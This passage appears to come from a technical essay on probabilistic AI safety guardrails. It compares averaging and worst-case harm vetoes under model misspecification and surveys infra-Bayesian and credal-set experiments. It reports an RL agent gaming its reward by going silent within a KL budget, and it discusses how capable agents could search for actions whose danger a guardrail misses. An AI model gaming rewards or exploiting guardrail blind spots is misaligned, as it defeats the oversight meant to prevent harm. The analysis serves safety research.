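Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one avoids good novelty as well as bad, and its safety depends on its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen add that nobody can compute the agent exactly, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

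### The log-odds trigger by this standard

The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also averages over theories, but it triggers on a rise in the log-odds of harm, which doesn't maximise expected utility. An answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, and an answer that raises it from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 2.2. With the threshold λ at 2.25, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second. If harm means a loss of 99, the first answer adds about 0.0009 to the expected loss and the second adds 39.6.

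For a benefit of 1 and a loss of 100, expected utility allows any answer that adds less than 0.01 to the probability of harm. No single λ can match this rule at every background risk, because λ would have to be about 9.2 when the background risk is one in a million and about 0.11 when it is 0.1.

The paper raises any probability below a small limit to that limit before taking logarithms, so that the results stay finite. If the designers set the limit at 0.0001, a rise in probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 would not change the results.

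The log-odds scale has an advantage when the probabilities come from an imperfect model. If the Predictor underestimates the odds of harm by the same factor whether or not it releases the answer, the error cancels out of the difference in log-odds but not out of an expected loss. This may be a good reason to use the trigger as an alarm, but a designer who wants to weigh harms against benefits would still need the probabilities.

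### A minority theory that is right

The main objection to any averaging rule, which Bengio and colleagues illustrate with a committee, is that the majority can outvote the member whose theory is correct. A larger loss L gives the minority more influence. Suppose a committee has 100 equally credible members, and one is certain that an action will cause harm while the others are certain that it won't. The average probability of harm is 0.01, so with a benefit of 1 the guardrail blocks the action once L is above 99. The disabled-recorder example has the same average, so the guardrail gives the same verdicts.

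This protection fails if the correct theory has a small enough posterior. A theory with a posterior of 0.001 can block the action by itself only if the loss is above 999, whereas a worst-case veto with a low enough α blocks the action whatever the loss. If the posteriors are right, letting the action through is correct, because such a theory is true in only one in a thousand cases. The exploding bandit, where averaging did about as well as the worst-case rule, was a case of this kind. The objection matters when the posteriors are wrong.

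A small error in the posteriors can change the guardrail's verdict. With L at 99, the verdict on the temperature increase reverses if the third theory's posterior rises from 0.010 to 0.0122, because the average is already close to the threshold. A designer can't count on knowing a posterior to within a fifth of its value.

Designers can check the probabilities against experience where mistakes are common, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. Language models tend to be overconfident, so Wang and colleagues combine a model's stated confidence with other evidence, such as a memory's age and source, and adjust the result to fit how often memories turned out to be wrong.

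### Losses large enough to swamp everything else

If the loss is very large, tiny probabilities can decide every case. With a benefit of 1 and a possible loss of a billion, the threshold is about one in a billion, so a theory that predicts certain disaster can block an action by itself even if its posterior is only one in a hundred million. The guardrail may therefore permit as little as a worst-case veto applied over every theory. A system that ranks options by expected utility would still choose one, but its choice could depend on differences between probabilities too small for anyone to estimate.

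The problem can arise even if no single disaster dominates. Suppose an action has a benefit of 1 and a 1 in 100 chance of a loss of 10, and each further possible loss is ten times larger and ten times less likely than the one before. Each adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so ten of them cancel the benefit. The tenth is a loss of 10 billion with a probability of one in 100 billion. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that uncertainty about how a system works produces such "fat tails" even after Bayesian learning, and that unlikely catastrophes can then dominate an economic analysis.

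Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of avoiding this has a drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

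The paradox also applies to losses. A guardrail that always accepts a slightly higher probability of harm to make the harm ten times smaller will go, step by step, from a minute chance of an astronomical loss to the certainty of a modest one. To avoid this, it has to refuse one of those steps or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Under expected value theory, refusing a step means limiting how bad an outcome can be. A designer could cap L at a million, so that a loss with a probability below about one in a million could never block an action with a benefit of 1. The guardrail would then treat a loss of a billion as no worse than a loss of a million. It would therefore allow a risk of the larger loss to avoid even a slightly higher risk of the smaller one. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such limits for bad outcomes,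 since extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they add up.

A designer who is unsure of a cap will also find it hard to defend. Suppose she is 99% confident that the loss should count as a million and 1% confident that it should count as a trillion. The weighted average is about ten billion, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the view she thinks unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that anyone who handles uncertainty about values by expected utility, and gives some weight to a view on which tiny chances of enormous payoffs can outweigh anything, will act in accordance with that view.

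A cap still seems the most practical choice for a guardrail. People can see the number and argue about it, and it keeps a far-fetched theory from blocking every useful action. But the cap has to be high enough to cover the disasters that the guardrail exists to prevent, and the resulting threshold may already be a probability too small for anyone to estimate.

### Putting a number on the loss

Many people are reluctant to say how many units of benefit would make up for a death or an explosion, but choosing a fixed threshold commits them to an answer. Under an averaging veto, setting C at 0.05 implies that a loss is 19 times as large as the benefit, and setting it at 0.001 implies a ratio of 999. The designer often doesn't need an exact ratio. For the temperature increase, she only has to decide whether an accident is more or less than about 114 times as bad as a successful increase is good.

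Medicine shows what happens when thresholds have no stated values behind them. Many guidelines for people who have had a blood clot call a five-year risk of another clot high if it is above 30% and low if it is at most 3%. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that it isn't clear how anyone calculated these figures. They propose that a patient should take a blood thinner if her risk without it is above

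*v* × *h*/*r*,

where *h* is the chance that the drug causes serious bleeding, *r* is the share of clots it prevents, and *v* is how bad she considers a bleed compared with a clot. If *h* is 0.02 and *r* is 0.8, a patient who considers them equally bad has a threshold of 2.5%. One who considers a bleed three times as bad has a threshold of 7.5%. With a 5% risk of another clot, the first patient should take the drug and the second should not.

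They also warn against counting the same probability twice, which a guardrail's designers could easily do. Suppose a leak has a probability of 0.1, and one leak in ten injures someone, at a loss of 1,000. The average loss per leak is 100, so the expected loss is 10. A designer who multiplies the average loss per leak by 0.01, the probability of an injury, gets 1 because she has included the chance that a leak injures someone twice. Both of her numbers are correct, but the guardrail would be far too permissive.

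### Staying close to a Bayesian predictor

Averaging can also fail when an AI agent searches for ways around it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) studied a common safety measure for language models. Developers first train a model to predict what people write, then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty if its behaviour moves too far from the original predictions, as measured by relative entropy. They hope that an agent that stays close to a predictor of trustworthy people will not do anything those people would never do.

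This hope fails if the predictor is Bayesian, because a Bayesian predictor averages over many models of the people it imitates. Suppose the people never take some action, but the predictor gives it a probability of 0.001 because it can't rule the action out. An agent that also takes the action with probability 0.001 is at zero distance from the predictor but infinitely far from the people.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is worst in new situations. For every model of the people, the predictor also has to consider a variant that behaves identically until some simple event happens for the first time, then starts maximising the agent's reward. No earlier data can count against the variant. Once the event happens, the agent can follow the variant and earn close to the maximum reward while staying only a modest distance from the predictor. That distance depends on the lengths of the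 programs that describe the event, the reward and one other quantity, not on how safely the people behaved. More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated, which happens extremely slowly.

The Golden Handcuffs proof relies on the same kind of variant, a possibility that the data can't rule out. In that proof, the possibility makes the agent cautious because it might bring a large loss, whereas here it gives the agent permission.

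To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, with Mixtral as both the predictor and the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. It had a total distance budget of 10 or 20 *nats* per conversation, and a behaviour that the predictor gives a probability of one in 22,000 uses about 10. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both had fallen silent, staying silent used almost none of the budget. Another language model, comparing transcripts, preferred the original predictor to the agent 85% of the time at the smaller budget and 89% at the larger one.

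Very likely, fewer than one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this, so the agent had moved further from people's behaviour than from the predictor's. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of the theory. The proof requires behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, whereas the silence earned a high reward but was simple for other reasons.

The result doesn't carry over directly to an average of harm probabilities. Giving some weight to a mistaken model in imitation makes a bad action look more acceptable, whereas giving some weight to a theory that predicts disaster in a harm guardrail makes the action look less acceptable. But an agent under strong pressure to earn reward would also look for actions whose harm the average underestimates, so the predictor's errors would matter most for those actions.

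Cohen and colleagues propose to stop averaging. They replace the predictor with the cautious imitator described earlier, which uses the lowest credible probability of each action and otherwise asks for help. If α is small enough for the true model of the people to stay in the credible set, an agent is at least as close to the people as it is to the imitator. The imitator gives probability zero to any action that the people would never take, so the agent can't take it either, however large its permitted distance from the imitator. But the agent may be unable to act without help, and may never do much that people wouldn't. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator well enough to test it on a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the credible set, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible without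 a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

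## The case for the worst case when every hypothesis is wrong

Any decision rule that relies on a set of models can be misled if the set leaves out an important possibility. Perhaps the best argument for ambiguity aversion starts from this problem. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes *misspecification*, where the correct theory may not be among those the decision maker considers, from ordinary ambiguity, where she assumes that one of them is correct.

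The argument has three premises:

1. A posterior is a reliable guide to action only if one of the theories considered is true or nearly true.
2. An AI system acting in the real world may have no such theory.
3. When every theory is wrong, using the worst case over them is safer than averaging them.

If all three hold, a guardrail for the real world should use the worst case.

### How a posterior goes wrong

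Suppose a sensor on the reactor gives a high reading on 30% of days, and raising the temperature would cause harm with probability 0.20. A guardrail uses two theories, both false, with equal priors.

| | Chance of a high reading | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| truth | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| cool theory | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| hot theory | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The cool theory fits the readings better. Its relative entropy from the truth is about 0.028 per reading, compared with 0.047 for the hot theory, so each reading shifts the odds towards the cool theory by about 2% on average. After 500 readings, the hot theory typically has a posterior of about 1 in 13,000, although it gives a more accurate probability of harm.

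*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews results showing that this is the general pattern. Under standard conditions, a posterior over false models concentrates on the one with the lowest relative entropy from the truth, and more data generally doesn't correct this. Its uncertainty estimates also become unreliable, because a 95% interval no longer contains the best-fitting value in 95% of repeated samples.

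The best-fitting theory can be badly wrong about harm because harm is rare. Suppose one theory assigns a probability of 0.1% to a harm whose true probability is 1%. Its relative entropy from the truth is about 0.014 per observation. A second theory is right about harm but assigns 60% to a reading that occurs half the time, and its relative entropy is about 0.020. The posterior therefore favours the first theory, which underestimates the risk of harm tenfold. A single odd reading can also distort the posterior. If one theory gives a sensor glitch a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a hundred, one glitch shifts the odds between them by a factor of 10,000, whatever they predict about harm.

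Jewson describes the remedy of raising the likelihood to a power below one, so that the data count for less. With a power of 0.1, the hot theory would still fade, but only after ten times as many readings. Another remedy is to replace the likelihood with a loss function chosen for the decision. A guardrail could score its theories on their harm predictions, but only where data about harm exist.

A simpler precaution is to check whether any theory fits the readings. After 500 days, the sensor would have given about 150 high readings. The cool theory predicts 100 and the hot theory 225, and both are off by more than five standard deviations. The guardrail could then stop relying on any of its theories and alert an operator. This check needs no ambiguity aversion, but it detects only errors that affect the readings.

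### Whether the truth is on the list

A designer can list every possibility for an urn or a simulated bandit. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) doubt that decision makers can usually do this, because models are deliberate simplifications. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) add that the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. No list of hypotheses an agent can compute with will describe all of that exactly.

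Kosoy and Pathak describe a version of this problem in which two players, Alice and Bob, each try to learn the other's strategy and assume that it belongs to a certain class. But a strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class. If Bob has to use a strategy outside the class to do well, Alice's assumption about him is false. A guardrail's assumptions about an agent could be false for the same reason if the agent learns how the guardrail works.

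A prior over every computable environment, like the one in Golden Handcuffs, would include the true environment if the world is computable, but nobody can compute with it. The second premise therefore seems right for open-ended deployments, though not for every narrow task.

### The maximum can miss the danger too

The third premise is the weakest. The guarantee of Bengio and colleagues requires α to be below δ times the true theory's prior. If the true theory is not among the hypotheses, its prior is zero, so no positive α meets this condition.

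In the sensor example with C at 0.05, an averaging veto typically blocks the temperature increase for about the first 96 readings, and a worst-case veto with α at 0.005 blocks it for about 280. After that, both allow an action whose true harm probability is four times the threshold. A tiny α would keep the hot theory for longer, but this would help only because that theory happens to overestimate the danger. If the hot theory gave a harm probability of 0.04, no α would lead to a veto.

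*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft that the forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against AI-written text, argues that checking whether the theories include the truth means checking that the system's whole model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. That seems right. The draft goes too far in also claiming that the guarantee has no fallback for theories that are approximately correct. Suppose a false theory gives every run of data at least 1/*k* of the probability that the true process gives it. Then the same supermartingale argument shows that this theory stays in the credible set with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as α is below δ times the theory's prior divided by *k*. While it stays there, the guardrail's figure can fall short of the true harm probability by no more than the theory's own figure does.

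But even a small error adds up over many readings. If the true chance of a high reading is 0.30, the likelihood of a theory that puts it at 0.31 typically falls behind that of the truth by a factor of only about 1.3 over 1,000 readings. Over 100,000 readings, the factor is about 16 billion.

Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the theories with the lowest relative entropy from the truth can stand in for a missing true theory, and the posterior then concentrates on them. This preserves the result about the posterior but not the bound on harm. In the sensor example, the cool theory would be the stand-in. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, find a similar limitation in worst-case rules that build their sets from a posterior. The sets shrink as the posterior concentrates, but misspecification remains,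 so Van Oosten and Wang treat it separately.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call maxmin *misspecification neutral*, because it gives no weight to anything outside the set of models. In their alternative, a decision maker who fears that all her models are wrong also considers distributions near them, with a penalty that grows with distance. They describe these extra distributions as a "protective belt". If relative entropy measures the distance, a guardrail would replace each theory's harm probability *h* with

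(1/κ) × ln(1 − *h* + *h* × e^κ),

where a larger κ means more distrust of the theories. With κ = 5, a harm probability of 0.02 becomes 0.27. The formula never changes which theory is the most alarming, so for a yes-or-no harm the belt has the same effect as a lower threshold. With C at 0.05 and κ = 5, the guardrail would veto any action whose highest harm probability is above about 0.0019. A harm probability of zero stays at zero, however large κ is. The belt therefore helps when theories underestimate a danger, but not when they all miss it.

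### False theories that err towards caution

A worst-case veto can work even when every theory is false, as long as some credible theory predicts harm whenever there is danger. The hot theory was false, but a veto based on it would have blocked the temperature increase.

Cohen's *Safety cases for Pessimism* argues for training an agent inside a pessimistic model of the world. An adversary learns this model, which must fit the data almost as well as the best available model but otherwise give the agent rewards as low as possible. If lies always earn the lowest reward in the training data, the adversary can choose a model in which all lies do, including ones too subtle for people to catch. The agent therefore learns not to lie, even if the most likely model punishes only the lies that people detect.

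Cohen applies the same idea to a puzzle in which an AI system guards a diamond. Developers train a "reporter" to state whether the diamond is still there, using people's judgments of video footage. The reporter might learn to report what the system knows, or only what a person watching the footage would believe. Cohen suggests training many reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports a theft. This works as long as one of them reports what the system knows.

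Much depends on how poorly the adversary's model is allowed to fit. If the limit applies to the average misfit per observation, an allowance of 0.02 would permit the hot theory forever, because it fits worse than the cool theory by only 0.019 per reading. But such a limit would also permit some far-fetched theories forever, and an agent can't act if the adversary can find a plausible disaster for every action.

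To reduce this drawback, Cohen proposes that the agent be pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether it is lying, and risk-neutral about others, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This looks practical for a guardrail, but it protects best against dangers that designers foresee well enough to provide data about. Cohen also says that too much pessimism would be a graceful failure, but that holds only when the agent can safely stop, unlike one in charge of an overheating reactor.

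### Hypotheses that leave things out

The guardrail's credible set is a collection of complete theories, whereas each infra-Bayesian hypothesis is itself a set of distributions that leaves part of the world undescribed.

For example, a hypothesis might put the chance of a high reading between 0.2 and 0.4 each day and the chance of harm from the temperature increase between 0.05 and 0.25. This hypothesis is true of the reactor above, and it would stay true if both chances drifted within those ranges for reasons it doesn't mention, such as the weather or the habits of the night shift. A hypothesis can therefore be true without being complete. The agent still needs a true hypothesis on its list, but a partial description is easier to get right than a full one. Bengio and colleagues hope to use partial theories for the same reason.

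A guardrail would take the worst case among the probabilities the hypothesis allows, so it would use 0.25 and veto the increase. However, a vague hypothesis can also block safe actions. If the true chance of harm were 0.01, a hypothesis that put it anywhere from 0 to 0.25 would still be true, but the guardrail would veto the action. A hypothesis that allows every probability is always true, but using it would lead the guardrail to veto every action.

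An infra-Bayesian agent can either average across hypotheses using prior weights or leave them unweighted and take the worst case across them. Aryal and colleagues built agents that can do either.

### Infra-Bayesian agents in small games

As a check, Aryal and colleagues first gave their agent a single weighted mixture of ordinary hypotheses. In four two-armed bandits, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

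Aryal and colleagues then used two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change every round, perhaps chosen by an adversary. The first arm's chance always lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. At worst, it loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while a Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can lose 0.5. The worst-case rule's advantage depends on that prior, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

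Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box with $10 only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent left the $1 whenever the predictor was accurate more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy. The test shows that the method can handle an environment that responds to the agent's policy, but it doesn't compare worst-case reasoning with averaging, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance.

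In the most informative experiment, one arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the arm that paid more often was also a trap, with a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agent had a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and planned for the worst case instead. The table shows how often catastrophes occurred and how much reward each agent lost compared with the best policy for the true world.

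| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median loss | 95th-percentile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

With a correct prior, the Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in mostly risky worlds. In mostly safe worlds, its median loss was about a hundredth of the infra-Bayesian agent's, though it had a few catastrophes. When the prior greatly underestimated the chance of a risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent did better on both typical and bad outcomes, even without an adversary. If the median losses are typical, a designer who puts the chance of a risky world at 1% would do better with the infra-Bayesian agent once more than about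 one world in 16 is risky.

Aryal and colleagues call the Bayesian agent's wrong prior misspecification, but that prior did include risky worlds and only gave them too little weight. The experiment therefore supports caution about priors more than caution about missing hypotheses.

### Wider sets for unfamiliar data

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, test a set of probability distributions that gets wider for unfamiliar inputs. Their method uses a neural network's internal representation to compare a new image with the training images, and adds up the evidence from similar ones to form a local estimate of the label probabilities. The set contains every distribution over the possible labels whose relative entropy from that estimate is below a limit. With a tenth of the evidence, the limit is ten times larger. The system then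 chooses the prediction with the best worst case over this set, counting only the part of each loss above a threshold.

They trained a network on medical images from the PathMNIST collection and tested it on new images, both clean and with five levels of corruption not chosen by an adversary. They measured the average of the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of losses. At every level of corruption, their method, which uses the worst-case rule, matched or beat two systems trained to avoid large losses and an older method for building sets combined with the same rule. Its average loss over all images was slightly higher on clean or lightly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones, which differed most from the training data.

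In a second case study, an agent plans a drive from a fixed set of records. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and has a better average reward than a long detour, but about 27% of drives on it end in a crash, as expected from three separate 10% risks. An agent that maximised expected reward using the observed crash rates always took the short route. A second agent used the same rates but tried to avoid the worst outcomes. It also took the short route when the records showed no crash, because it estimated the risk as zero. A third agent, which considered a set of possible crash rates, took the detour every time and never crashed. Its worst outcome was better and its average reward was lower, again without an adversary.

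The second agent represents averaging poorly because it takes the observed crash rate as its estimate. If a cell's crash probability is 10%, five records of it will show no crash 59% of the time, and the agent will then estimate the probability as zero. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would average over the possible rates and estimate one in seven. With the same dislike of bad outcomes, she might well have taken the detour too.

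### What the worst case costs to compute

Kosoy and Pathak's efficient bandit algorithm covers only one special case of infra-Bayesian hypotheses, in which the arms and outcomes each form a round ball and a hypothesis fixes some linear relations between an arm and its average outcome.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. One change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all ways to divide a probability of one among several outcomes. Another is to let the arms form a general polytope. Even an agent that knew the true hypothesis would then find it hard to pick the best arm. In another example, learning the hypothesis is hard even though picking the arm is easy.

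A guardrail's task is easier because it only has to evaluate the action an agent proposes. Finding the worst outcome of one action is a routine calculation for a single hypothesis with linear constraints. Kosoy and Pathak also note that learning is efficient when there are only a few arms.

Their results are theorems about play against an adversary, without experiments. The theorems define regret relative to the best worst-case value, so in an environment more favorable than the worst case, a learner can have low regret and still get much less reward than the best arm would give.

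### From small environments to capable agents

These experiments show that worst-case rules can run on a computer and prevent disasters that some averaging agents fail to avoid. They provide less evidence about what happens when the correct theory is missing, because in the trap game and the driving task the researchers knew the danger and gave the agent a way to represent it. The test with corrupted images is closer to the real problem, but the loss it measures is a poor prediction, and nothing in it searches for images that the system will misjudge. A capable agent might search for actions whose danger a guardrail overlooks.

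A small change to the exploding bandit would test the argument more directly. Under every theory in the game, an arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has. Suppose one pair of features, when an arm has both, also adds a bonus of 3 to its average reward. None of the 1,024 theories includes this bonus. If an arm has only those two features and both count towards the reward, its average is 5, above the explosion limit of about 4.1, and its true harm probability is about 0.82. The highest harm probability for this arm under any of the theories is about 0.02. With C at 0.05, a worst-case veto would allow the arm even with the smallest possible α, and so would an averaging veto.
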